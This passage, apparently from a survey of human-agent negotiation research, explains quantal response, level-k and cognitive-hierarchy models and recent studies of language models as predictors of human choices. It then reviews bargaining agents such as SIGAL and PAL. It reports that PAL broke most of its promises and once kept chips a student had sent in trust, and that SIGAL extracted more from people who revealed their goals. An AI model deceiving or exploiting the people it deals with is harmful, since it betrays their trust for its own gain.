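Hazon and colleagues attribute the agent's success in the city game to an outcome that people find acceptable anyway, and to a protocol in which careless offers hurt whoever makes them. They also note that the agent's offers tend to move up the person's ranking. In the six-outcome example, the agent offers the person's sixth choice, then their fifth, then their fourth. The agent is only following its strategy, but the person may see this as a series of concessions, which the fishing agent never made. The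 researchers didn't vary the protocol, so these explanations are conjectures too.

In both settings, an angry partner can also do little damage, and this similarity may matter more. If a provider refuses the customer agent, the agent can still turn to the rival or walk to a goal with its own chips. In the city game, nobody can break off the talks. By contrast, a student could walk out of the fishing dispute. When people bargained over 20 dollars, the most lopsided results disappeared once either player could quit. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison with an equilibrium agent, for example by giving players of the city game a way to cancel the retreat.

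## Predicting what people choose in games

The SP-RAP provider improved on the equilibrium agent partly by using the measured share of customers who reached their goal instead of an assumption about people. That share came from earlier games with the same rules, so it does not help in a game with different rules. A response model predicts choices from a game's payoffs, so it can be applied to any game, including one that nobody has played.

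### The main response models

A lopsided version of matching pennies shows how the models differ. A match on heads pays the first player 4 points instead of 1, and the loser gets 0 instead of losing a penny.

| First player's payoff, second player's payoff | Second shows heads | Second shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| First shows heads | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the first player shows heads half the time and the second shows heads one time in five. The prediction for the first player is odd because it would still be one half if a match on heads paid that player 4,000 points. The first player's mix has to leave the second player indifferent between heads and tails, and the second player's payoffs haven't changed. Most people in the first player's position would probably show heads more than half the time, because a match on heads pays them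 more.

Quantal response captures this. In its usual form, the logit, the probability of heads is:

*p*(heads) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*η* × [*EU*(heads) − *EU*(tails)]))

*EU* is expected utility, the average payoff given what the player believes about the other player. When the precision *η* is zero, the player chooses at random, and as *η* grows, the player chooses the better option more reliably. Suppose the first player thinks the second is equally likely to show heads or tails. Heads is then worth 2 points on average and tails 0.5, so the first player shows heads 82 percent of the time with *η* = 1 and 99 percent of the time with *η* = 3. Security planners use the same formula to predict what attackers will do.

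The formula uses the player's belief as an input and doesn't specify where it comes from. In a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, each player's belief has to match how often the other actually makes each choice, including the effect of noise. With *η* = 1 in the coin game, the first player shows heads 72 percent of the time and the second 39 percent, and each percentage is the quantal response to the other. If the second player shows heads 39 percent of the time, heads earns the first player 1.56 points on average and tails 0.61. Putting that difference into the formula gives 72 percent.

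Level-k reasoning drops the requirement that beliefs be correct. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other player, and most versions assume that this player chooses at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the coin game, a level-1 first player goes for the big prize and shows heads. A level-2 second player expects heads and shows tails, and a level-3 first player expects tails and also shows tails. Modelers often add quantal response, so that players at each level reply with noise and expect noise from the level below.

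Cognitive hierarchy models are similar, except that a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the next one down. The prediction for a population is the average of the predictions for each level, weighted by how common that level is. The table uses *η* = 1 wherever there is noise, and a hierarchy of 40 percent level 0, 40 percent level 1 and 20 percent level 2.

| Model | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads |
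|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |
| Level 1, no noise | 100% | 50% |
| Level 2, no noise | 100% | 0% |
| Level 1 with noise | 82% | 50% |
| Level 2 with noise | 82% | 35% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with noise | 69% | 48% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 72% | 39% |

All of these treat points as utility. Two common corrections change the utilities and leave the rest of the model alone. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for inequality aversion. If a player gets *x* and the other player gets *y*, the player's utility is:

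*U* = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here *α* measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and *β*, which is no larger than *α*, measures how much they dislike being ahead. Take a responder in the ultimatum game with *α* = 0.5. An offer of 2 units out of 10 leaves them 6 behind, so its utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Refusing has a utility of 0, so they refuse. An offer of 3 has a utility of 1, so they accept. With quantal response at *η* = 1, the responder instead accepts 2 units 27 percent of the time, 3 units 73 percent and 5 units 99 percent.

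The other correction is for risk. A standard formula is *U*(*x*) = (1 − *e*^(−*rx*)) / *r*, where a larger *r* means a stronger dislike of risk. (SP-RAP used the same formula for its own payoffs.) With *r* = 0.5, the prize of 4 points in the coin game is worth only 2.2 times as much as the prize of 1, and the level-1 first player shows heads 62 percent of the time instead of 82 percent.

A researcher who saw only this game couldn't tell that the cause was risk aversion. A player who cares only about points but chooses more noisily, with *η* at about 0.31, also shows heads 62 percent of the time. The researcher would need many different games to separate the two explanations.

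### A test on 2,416 games

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 times as many games as the largest earlier analysis. The researchers generated 1,208 games with two players and two options each, and presented every game from both players' sides, giving 2,416 games in all. They recruited 4,900 people in the United States, and 4,673 finished. Those who finished each played 20 different games, with a new partner every time, and saw no results until the end. Together they made 93,460 decisions.

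For each game, the models predicted the share of people who chose each option. Zhu and colleagues scored them by completeness, a scale whose bottom is a guess of 50 percent for every option in every game. The top is a neural network trained on the same data to predict the shares directly from the payoffs, with no theory of behavior built in.

completeness = (model's improvement over the 50 percent guess) / (network's improvement over the 50 percent guess)

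A model with a completeness of 82 percent therefore achieves 82 percent of the network's improvement, which doesn't mean that it predicts 82 percent of choices correctly. No model could have predicted the shares perfectly, because with about 39 choices per game, chance alone moves a typical share by 6 or 7 percentage points.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% |
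| Level 1 with noise | 77.5% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| The same, with noise that varies by game | 91% |
| Mixed levels, risk aversion, and levels, noise and beliefs about the other's noise that vary by game | 97% |

The second and third rows come from a preprint of the study, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), which put Nash equilibrium at 24 percent. Both this figure and the study's overstate how accurate its predictions were. The researchers scored Nash equilibrium only on how well its predictions rose and fell with people's choices, because its average squared error in the preprint was 0.1625, nearly twice the 0.0875 from always guessing 50 percent. An equilibrium often predicts that everyone will choose the same option. If 60 percent of people do, the prediction is off by 40 points and the 50 percent guess by only 10.

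Most of the improvement over Nash equilibrium comes from adding noise. Requiring players to have correct beliefs does not improve predictions further, since quantal response equilibrium predicted choices slightly less accurately than a level-1 model, in which a player assumes that the other chooses at random.

The remaining gap came largely from treating all games as equally hard. When Zhu and colleagues let a neural network set the amount of noise for each game and left the rest of the level-1 model unchanged, completeness rose from 82 to 91 percent. According to the fitted models, people's ability to find their best option varies more from game to game than their ability to predict the other player.

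The researchers then looked for features that make a game hard. A game tends to be easier if one equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff, and harder if finding the equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning or if each option is better against only one of the other player's two choices. For example, it is harder to choose between payoffs of "10 or 0" and "0 or 10" than between "10 or 9" and "1 or 0", where the first option is better whatever the other player does.

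They combined such features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. In games with a higher index, people took longer and felt less sure of their choices, but the correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24). The features explained only a third of the variation in the fitted noise, so much of what makes a game hard is still unknown. The prediction model also did well on the new games. In the preprint's version of this test, the model whose three parameters all varied by game explained 91 percent of the variation in choice shares, compared with 76 percent for the level-1 model with noise and risk aversion and 26 percent for Nash equilibrium.

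An agent that bargains with someone needs more than these data provide. The participants played each game once and got no feedback, so the data don't show how people adapt to a partner. They had two options, laid out in a table, and could earn a bonus of at most 50 cents. The researchers also excluded games in which every equilibrium is mixed, such as matching pennies.

A model that predicts what share of people will choose each option is also less reliable for predicting one person's choice than its score suggests. If it correctly predicts that 60 percent of people will pick an option, an agent that counts on its partner to pick that option will be wrong 40 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues studied variation across games but not across people.

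### How much people reason about the other player

A level-k model's predictions depend heavily on what its level-0 players do, because every higher level responds to them directly or indirectly. The simplest assumption is that level-0 players choose at random, but researchers have improved predictions by instead using rules of thumb that don't involve predicting the other player. For example, a level-0 player might pick the option with the highest possible payoff, the one with the best worst case, or one that could lead to an equal split.

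GameNet, a neural network from 2016, learns level-0 behavior (play that involves no reasoning about the other player) from data, then adds steps of reasoning. d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) proved in *ElementaryNet* that the level-0 part can also reason about the other player. With the right weights, it computes a quantal response to an opponent who goes for their own highest possible payoff. A fitted GameNet therefore can't show how much people reason about each other, since the level-0 part may include some of that reasoning.

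D'Eon and colleagues designed their own network, ElementaryNet, so that its level-0 part can't reason strategically. Before that part processes a game, a simple function reduces the two payoffs of each outcome to a single number, such as the player's own payoff, the other player's payoff, their sum or their difference. A network needs the other player's payoffs to predict their choice, and the player's own payoffs to respond well to that prediction. The single number doesn't preserve enough information about both, and d'Eon and colleagues proved that no combination of such parts can reason strategically.

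D'Eon and colleagues compared the networks on 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 earlier studies. On its own, the level-0 part of ElementaryNet predicted worse than a two-parameter model that starts from random play and adds reasoning. With one level of reasoning added, ElementaryNet predicted as well as GameNet. This is good evidence that people's choices in these games depend on some thought about the other player, but weaker evidence of how deep that thought goes. Adding a second or third level made the predictions worse, but the researchers suspect that the larger models were overfitting, or learning accidents of the data.

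### Readable programs for repeated play

None of these models learns during a game, but an agent often meets the same person many times. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) models repeated play using an existing dataset of rock-paper-scissors. It contains 129,087 choices by 411 people, who played 300-round games against one of 15 bots. Some bots followed a simple pattern, such as playing whatever would have beaten the person's last move. Others looked for patterns in the person's moves and exploited them.

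The researchers used AlphaEvolve to search for a model instead of writing one by hand. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. The search started from a program that gives each move a probability of one third, which is the Nash equilibrium. Each new program had to predict a player's next move from the history of the game. Its score depended on how simple its code was and how well it predicted games not used to fit its parameters. The researchers set aside half of the games for the final test.

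The best program for human play predicted choices significantly better than experience-weighted attraction, an older type of learning model that Wang and colleagues had extended to account for the last two rounds. The program did about as well as a recurrent neural network, which is much harder to interpret.

They then examined the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one. It has three main parts:

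- a table of how well each move has paid off after each combination of the two players' previous moves, with recent results counting more
- a count of how often the opponent has played each move, from which it works out a good reply
- a tendency to repeat the last move

In level-k terms, this is a level-1 player, who responds to the opponent's habits without considering that the opponent may be doing the same. The count also ignores the order of moves, so it can show that a bot plays a lot of paper but not that it plays paper after rock. The programs that AlphaEvolve found for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, two language models from 2025, track such sequences. The two models won more often than people did and found the bots' patterns sooner.

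Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how people play, since a program can predict well without working as people do. The program fitted to human play describes an average player of one game. Most participants played only once, which gives too little data to fit a program to each participant. People may also play differently against a bot than against another person.

### Language models as predictors of people

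Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so they might be able to predict people's choices without these formulas. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing models' predictions with people's answers to 9,831 problems. Each problem was a choice between gambles, such as 5 dollars for certain or an even chance of 10. This is easier than predicting play in a game because there is no other player to reason about.

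Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict which gambles people would choose. When it reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.61. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what people had done.

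People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second experiment, GPT-4o and human subjects inferred a person's preferences from that person's choices, and their inferences matched almost perfectly (0.97). Both the model and the subjects treated the chooser as more rational than people are. A designer who judges a model's predictions by whether they sound plausible may therefore miss the error.

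GPT-4o dates from 2024, and results with newer models are mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran classic experiments on human biases with several families of models. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs.

In games, capable models often play closer to equilibrium than people do. In one such game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is 0. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player responds with 33, and a level-2 player responds to that with 22. People's first guesses average about 37. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which models guessed about 18.

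Models can also cooperate more than people do. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews studies in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the result shows that designers can't correct for the bias by assuming that every model is too rational.

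Models also vary less than people. In *Colonel Blotto*, players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people outperformed language models in a Blotto tournament and that the models' allocations were more stereotyped. An agent prepared for opponents like these models would not be ready for the full range of human play.

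These newer studies tested what models choose themselves. None repeated Liu and colleagues' main test, which asked models to predict what people will choose, so it is uncertain how much of that error persists in current models. But the studies give designers good reason not to use a model's own move as a forecast of a person's.

One remedy is to train a language model on people's choices, as Marcel Binz and colleagues did with Centaur (*Nature*, 2025). They started from Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and trained it on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. As Orr, Pirolli and colleagues (2025) recount in *Not Even Wrong*, Centaur predicted people's choices better than every specialized model built for a particular task.

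Orr and colleagues object that Centaur models behavior without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that a system can match people's outputs without producing them in a human way. This matters to psychologists, but an agent's designer can use an opaque model if its forecasts are right. An opaque model can also help improve a readable one. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes how Centaur's developers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a hand-built model missed, then revised the hand-built model until it predicted as well as Centaur.

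A more serious problem for designers is whether the forecasts stay accurate beyond the next choice. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a task with two options, one that pays off 80 percent of the time and one that pays off 20 percent. After 50 trials, the probabilities swap. A rule that repeats the player's last choice can predict most of their moves, because it is wrong mainly when the player switches. But when the same rule is used to play the game, it never adapts to the swap.

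Centaur had a milder form of the same weakness. Given a player's actual history, it predicted the next choice better than Llama did. When it continued from its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. The players in this test were simulated by a simple learning model, but Centaur also failed to match human data in another task from its training, where people explore more when they have more choices left and Centaur did not. On a card-sorting test outside its training, a specialized model was better both at predicting people and at playing like them.

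An agent that plans a negotiation several offers ahead would have to rely on simulated replies after the first offer, and Centaur did worst when it relied on them.

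## Choosing offers with a model of the human partner

An agent that can estimate how likely a person is to accept each possible offer does not have to assume that the person will play an equilibrium. It can calculate what each offer is worth on average and make the best one:

value of an offer = *P*(accept) × value of the deal + *P*(refuse) × value of continuing

In the ultimatum game, a refusal ends the game and leaves both sides with nothing, so continuing is worth zero. Suppose the agent has 10 units to divide, and its response model gives these invented probabilities:

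| Offer to the person | Agent keeps | Chance of acceptance | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.65 | 4.55 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.85 | 5.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.95 | 4.75 |

The best offer is 4. The equilibrium offer of 1 earns about a third as much.

In a longer negotiation, bargaining continues after a refusal. If the agent expects to get 3 units on average after a refusal, an offer of 4 is worth 5.1 + 0.15 × 3 = 5.55, and an offer of 3 is worth 4.55 + 0.35 × 3 = 5.6. The offer of 3 is now slightly better, so the agent can ask for a little more for itself. It calculates the value of continuing by backward induction from the last round, but uses predicted replies instead of perfectly rational ones.

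An agent can estimate the probability that people will accept an offer from their replies in earlier games. Lin and Kraus (2010), in *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?*, describe an agent that learned what to offer in the ultimatum game by playing a series of people once each. If someone accepted 4 units, the agent also counted every higher offer as accepted, and if someone refused 3, it counted every lower offer as refused. The agent earned more on average than people did.

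### Bargaining over several issues

Raz Lin, Kraus and colleagues built QOAgent after the fishing agent. They designed it for negotiations in which each side knows only its own preferences, and described it in *Negotiating with bounded rational agents in environments with incomplete information* (2008). They tested it in two scenarios. In one, England and Zimbabwe negotiate over an international tobacco treaty. In the other, an employer and a job candidate settle terms after a successful interview.

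QOAgent assumes that the other side is one of a few types, each with its own way of scoring deals. One type might care about the long term and another about immediate benefits. After every offer or reply, the agent updates the probability of each type with Bayes' rule. Suppose these two types start equally likely, and the other side makes an offer that the long-term type would make 60 percent of the time and the short-term type 20 percent. The probability of the long-term type rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

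The agent rates each deal for both sides and chooses the one whose lower rating is highest, instead of maximizing its average score. If one deal is rated 9 for the agent and 2 for the person, and another is rated 6 and 5, the agent chooses the second because its lower rating is 5 rather than 2. This rule is a rough substitute for estimating how likely the person is to accept, since people will probably refuse a deal that is bad for them.

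For comparison, the researchers computed a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every type of each player does as well as it can given the probabilities of the other player's types. Kraus reports that an agent following this equilibrium would have offered the other side much less than people got when they negotiated with each other. She concluded that people would have refused its offers, which is likely, but the researchers never had such an agent negotiate with people.

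QOAgent scored higher than people in both scenarios, but the difference was significant for only one side in each (England and the job candidate). *An Automated Agent for Bilateral Negotiations with Bounded Rational Agents* (Wilkenfeld, Barry and colleagues, 2006) had reported the same pattern for an earlier version, which did significantly better than people on one side and about as well on the other. Kraus attributes QOAgent's success partly to the fact that it judged offers by their scores, while people seemed to care more about what the offers contained, especially in the job scenario, where they could easily imagine themselves in the role.

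Oshrat, Lin and Kraus (2009), in *Facing the challenge of human-agent negotiations via effective general opponent modeling*, extended QOAgent with records of past negotiations by other people. The resulting agent, KBAgent, uses a fairly small number of these sessions to estimate how likely people are to accept each offer and what they will probably propose. It relies on this general model because it meets each person only once. KBAgent scored higher than QOAgent, and significantly higher than people in both roles. The two agents choose between deals in the same way, so KBAgent's advantage over QOAgent is good evidence that the records helped.

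Both agents communicated through menus or a structured language. When researchers gave KBAgent a module that translated typed messages into its formal language, its scores were fairly low. People in a chat tend to settle one issue at a time. They might agree on the salary before they discuss the company car, but KBAgent proposed complete packages and had trouble reaching partial agreements.

*NegoChat*, by Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues, presents an agent for this style of bargaining. As Kraus describes it, the agent opens with a complete package to anchor the talks. If the person refuses, it takes up the issues one by one, in the order of urgency that people usually give them. The order comes from aspiration adaptation theory, an account of how people pursue several goals without weighing them all against one another.

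In the job scenario, NegoChat scored significantly higher than KBAgent did with the same language module, and took less time. But people scored lower on average against NegoChat than against KBAgent, and the combined score did not improve significantly, so some of the agent's gain came out of the person's score. Kraus did not consider this a fault, because the aim was to maximize the agent's own score.

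### Revelation games

QOAgent has to infer the other side's preferences from the offers that side makes. In a revelation game, players can disclose their preferences before they bargain. This makes it easier to find a good deal, but the other side also learns how much it can demand.

Peled, Gal and Kraus (2011) studied such games in *A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games*, using Colored Trails, the research platform behind the contract game. Its colored squares stand for tasks, and its chips stand for the skills or resources the tasks require. Gal, Kraus and colleagues (2011) argue in *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures* that this abstraction suits comparisons between countries because it avoids subjects with religious or other cultural associations.

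In the revelation game, each player's goal is one of two squares, and only that player knows which. Both players first decide whether to reveal their goal, and they cannot lie about it. One player then proposes an exchange of chips. The other can accept or make a counteroffer, and if the counteroffer fails, there is no deal. A player earns 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each leftover chip, and loses 10 for each square short of the goal.

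On one of the boards, each player needs one more chip and scores 80 points without a deal. In equilibrium, neither reveals their goal, and the first proposer offers 21 chips in return for two. This gains the proposer 25 points and the other player 215. The first proposer offers so much because the other player could refuse and then make the final offer, taking nearly everything, as in the ultimatum game.

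Across 118 games, the equilibrium agent opened by offering people an average gain of 219 points and keeping 20 for itself. People accepted 82 percent of these offers. When the agent made the final offer, it offered people 25 points and kept 215, and they refused 54 percent of the time.

Peled (2011) suggests that the agent did worse than people overall because people were reluctant to accept its final offers. But its opening offers seem to have hurt its score more. A final offer that earned 215 points 46 percent of the time averaged 99 points, while an accepted opening offer earned only 20. Peled also found that equilibrium agents did as well as people when making the final offer. The agent's generous opening offers were also unnecessary, because people did not make the ruthless final offers it was trying to avoid. In final offers to other people, they offered an average of 81 points.

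Peled and colleagues built another agent, SIGAL, which estimates the chance that a person will accept an offer. It applies the same S-shaped formula as quantal response to a weighted sum of several features. The responder's own gain has the largest weight, 0.96. The amount by which the proposer would gain more than the responder has a weight of −0.79, which lowers the estimate for offers that favor the proposer. Other features describe the previous offer and whether each player revealed their goal.

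SIGAL also has to predict counteroffers. It assumes that people reciprocate, so that someone who refuses an offer worth 100 points to them will make a counteroffer worth 100 points to SIGAL. With these predictions it can calculate the value of every offer in both rounds.

The table compares SIGAL's results in 110 games with those of people playing each other. All the differences were significant, although the human baseline was only 22 games.

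| Result | SIGAL | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain when proposing in the first round | 111 | 87 |
| Average gain when proposing in the last round | 121 | 77 |
| Games without a deal | 2% | 27% |

Peled, Gal and Kraus (2014) extended the study to 260 students and 143 workers recruited online, in a paper with the same title. People accepted 83 percent of SIGAL's final offers, compared with 63 percent of final offers made by other people.

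People also gained more when they played SIGAL, averaging 112 points compared with 91 when they played each other. SIGAL offered them more than other people did while still asking, in the 2011 study, for about as much for itself as people did, so it must have found exchanges that people had missed. But it took advantage of people who revealed their goal. When they did, its opening offers gave it 14 points more than they gave the person, and when they didn't, 3 points less. The model had learned that people who reveal their goal accept offers more readily.

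### Agreements that nobody enforces

In the revelation game, the program transfers the chips as soon as the players agree. In another version of Colored Trails, the players send the chips themselves. Each player starts with 24 chips, eight steps from the goal. In every round, the players negotiate an exchange, decide at the same time how many of the promised chips to send, and then may each move one step. Both players need chips from the other to reach the goal on one board, but only one player does on a second board.

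The equilibrium agent breaks every agreement. In the last transfer, each chip a player keeps is worth 5 points and the other player cannot retaliate, so a rational player sends nothing. By backward induction, neither player has a reason to keep a promise in earlier rounds either. In preliminary experiments, Kraus found that an agent playing this way usually failed to reach its goal, presumably because people stopped sending chips to a partner that never sent any.

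Gal and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in PURB, whose rules they wrote by hand because they had no data on how people would play. PURB keeps its first agreement in full. After that, it sends all the promised chips to a partner with a good record and none to one with a poor record. For partners in between, its decision depends on which player still needs the other. The 209 participants were students in the United States or Lebanon. PURB averaged 170 points to the Americans' 146, but when it played the Lebanese students, it averaged 159 to their 180. The researchers explain that PURB sorted partners into only three levels of reliability and overestimated how reliable the Lebanese students were, and that these students took advantage of it.

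In *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation*, Haim, Gal and colleagues (2012) replaced PURB's rules with predictions learned from data. Their agent, PAL, predicts whether a person will accept an offer, how much of a promise they will keep, and how likely each player is to reach the goal. It plans two rounds ahead and uses an estimate for later rounds.

PAL also adapts to each partner by estimating their reliability on a scale where 1 means they sent everything they promised. After each exchange, the new estimate is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the latest result. If a partner with an estimate of 0.5 then keeps a promise in full, their estimate rises to 0.65.

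PAL played one game with each of 157 students. Each table cell gives PAL's average score, followed by the average score of the people who played the same role.

| Country (students) | Both players need chips | Needs no chips | Needs chips from a partner who doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon (48) | 107, 73 | 212, 196 | 79, 15 | 133, 95 |
| United States (46) | 188, 47 | 226, 172 | 164, 9 | 193, 76 |
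| Israel (63) | 123, 78 | 208, 183 | 128, 33 | 153, 98 |

PAL outscored people in every role and country, and it reached the goal significantly more often. But the people in the table were PAL's opponents, so its lead widened when they scored less. Earlier results with PURB on the same kinds of boards suggest that this mattered a great deal. American students averaged 146 points against PURB and 76 against PAL, while Lebanese students averaged 180 and 95.

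In Lebanon, PAL beat the students it played and earned 133 points, while PURB lost to its student opponents but earned 159. This is only a rough comparison because the two studies had different participants.

PAL gained partly by breaking promises. In the United States its reliability averaged 0.19, against 0.60 for the people it played. When keeping an agreement would have given the person enough chips to reach the goal, PAL's reliability was at most 0.14 in any country. In a game that Haim and colleagues call typical of Lebanon, PAL honored a first exchange of two chips for two. The student then sent the chips PAL needed to reach the goal, and PAL sent nothing back.

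The psychologist Michele Gelfand, who worked on both PURB and PAL, had doubts about this kind of agent. Kraus recalls her arguing that a negotiating agent has to be cooperative, because people break agreements they consider unfair. Kraus replied that the agent should maximize its expected utility, and that any such consequences of unfairness belong in the utility function. Both points fit the general rule, since a partner's future distrust lowers the value of continuing. But each student played PAL only once, so it never had to deal again with anyone it had cheated.

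In the second year of the Human-Agent League, part of the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, each person negotiated repeatedly with the same agent. *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) reports that the most successful agent exchanged favors across negotiations. This strategy works only if people expect the agent to repay them.

### When the response model is wrong

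All these agents choose the offer with the highest predicted payoff, so a prediction error affects their earnings only if it changes which offer they choose. In the ultimatum example, suppose the model estimates the chance that people accept 3 units at 0.75 instead of the true 0.65. Offering 3 then appears to be worth 5.25 units, so the agent chooses it over offering 4, which is worth 5.10. It earns 4.55 on average, a loss of 0.55 units per game. If the model instead estimates the chance at 0.55, the agent still offers 4 and loses nothing.

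Errors that make an offer look too good are therefore the dangerous ones, and an agent that compares many offers is likely to encounter some. One of SIGAL's boards allowed 2^24 different offers, nearly 17 million, and people had responded to only a tiny fraction of them. Peled and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting 170 games in which people played a program that made random offers. These games showed how people respond to offers that nobody would normally make.

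Their way of choosing a model may have brought some of the problem back. They fitted ten versions of the acceptance model, then compared them by SIGAL's expected earnings if each were correct. If they picked the version with the highest expected earnings, as seems likely, they favored the one with the most optimistic predictions about people.

People also behave differently with different partners. In PAL's training data, American students who needed no chips from their partner had a reliability of 0.1. When students in that position played PAL, their reliability was 0.69. Haim and colleagues think the students were responding to PAL, which kept more of its promises when it depended on the other player. PAL's reliability was 0.38 at the start of these games and averaged 0.48 over all the rounds. PAL could correct its first estimate because the game lasted several rounds, but an agent that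 makes one offer to each person cannot.

Robust planning tries to limit the damage from wrong estimates in advance. The agent considers a range of plausible estimates and chooses the offer with the highest worst-case payoff. Suppose it has seen few replies to an offer of 4 units, so the chance of acceptance could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.95. It has seen many replies to even splits and is confident that people accept at least 93 percent of them. At worst, an offer of 4 earns 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and an even split earns 0.93 × 5 = 4.65, so the agent proposes the even split. If the original estimates were right, this caution lowers its earnings by 0.35 units per game. The designer still has to decide how wide the range should be.

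Risk aversion, which SIGAL shares with SP-RAP, can have a similar effect. If the agent in the ultimatum example values a deal at the square root of its share, offering 4 is worth 0.85 × √6 = 2.08 and an even split is worth 0.95 × √5 = 2.12. It again proposes the even split, but because it is averse to the risk of refusal rather than because it allows for error in its estimates.

PAL made only offers that appeared in its training data, a rule that Haim and colleagues intended to make it seem more human. This rule also keeps PAL from making offers it has no evidence about. To make PAL less predictable, they had it choose at random among offers within 10 points of the best, which also keeps it from depending on small differences between uncertain estimates. They did not test PAL without these rules, so it is unclear how much either one helped.

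### Moving to new people and new games

A response model takes a lot of data and time to build. PAL's training data came from 398 games, more than twice as many as were used to test it, and each game took a session of 70 to 80 minutes. Data was especially hard to collect in Lebanon, where the researchers had little access to participants. People there also varied so little in how they kept promises that the data did not show how they would react to an unusual partner, so the researchers ran 64 extra games there with a less reliable version of PURB.

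Data from one group of people may not describe another. In SIGAL's larger study, students accepted 59 percent of first-round offers and online workers accepted 75 percent. Peled and colleagues found considerable variation between countries, and suggested that a separate model for each country might predict better. Kraus's group developed NegoChat with data from Israel and Egypt, and had to spend a lot of time and effort before they could use it elsewhere.

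Small changes to the rules can be easier to handle than a completely new setting. Kraus reports that her group adapted SIGAL to similar games without collecting new data, probably because gains and inequality mean much the same thing on any board. A completely new setting still required new data and much work on the model.

An agent that learns about people may still not outperform them. Lin and Kraus describe AutONA, a trading agent from 2003 that used prices from earlier experiments to estimate what each person would accept. It did worse than people at first, and about as well after its designers adjusted its settings. Another agent guessed people's preferences from their offers and made gradual concessions. People who played the buyer against it did somewhat better than agents in that role, and its designers thought people had pushed it into conceding too much.

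More recent agents try to use less data about people. *Conflict-based negotiation strategy for human-agent negotiation* (2023) notes that most methods for learning an opponent's preferences were designed for programs, which can exchange hundreds of offers, whereas people rarely exchange more than 20 or 30. Its method looks for cause-and-effect patterns in a person's few offers to learn which outcomes they prefer.

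*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) returns to equilibrium play and corrects it with data. When dividing a sum, the agent calculates its equilibrium demand and caps it at 70 percent of the total. It also sets a target based on what a pool of players has earned, starting at the 90th percentile of their payoffs and later dropping to the 25th. The agent demands whichever is higher, but never less than 52 percent or more than 80. For example, if the equilibrium demand is 91 percent and the target is 74, the agent lowers the first to 70 and asks for 74. The fishing agent's owner had to choose such adjustments by hand, but here some of them come from data. The targets are based on one pool of players, however, and would probably need replacing for another.

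*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (2025) describes how to build the opponent model without records of human bargaining. The system trains a population of simulated opponents by repeatedly finding good replies to the strategies it already has, and uses bargaining theory to decide how much weight to give each one. During a negotiation, the agent updates its beliefs about which of these opponents the other player resembles, much as QOAgent does with its types, and searches ahead for a good move.

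The researchers tested these agents with people in Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide a set of items without knowing what each item is worth to the other. The best agent's deals had a combined value similar to that of deals between people. This result is more modest than SIGAL's, but SIGAL first needed more than two hundred games with people.

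## Security and persuasion games, where the person makes one choice

In security and persuasion games, the person usually makes a single choice, such as which target to attack or which road to take. A person who bargains with an agent has many chances to refuse, retaliate or break a promise. Kraus concluded that equilibrium strategies are beneficial in security and persuasion games, possibly with some allowance for human error, and she suspected that the single choice was the reason.

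### Random patrols

A museum has one guard and two exhibits, a diamond worth 4 to a thief and a painting worth 2. A thief who goes for the guarded exhibit gets 0. If the guard always stands by the diamond, the thief takes the painting and gets 2, so the museum does better by randomizing the guard's position.

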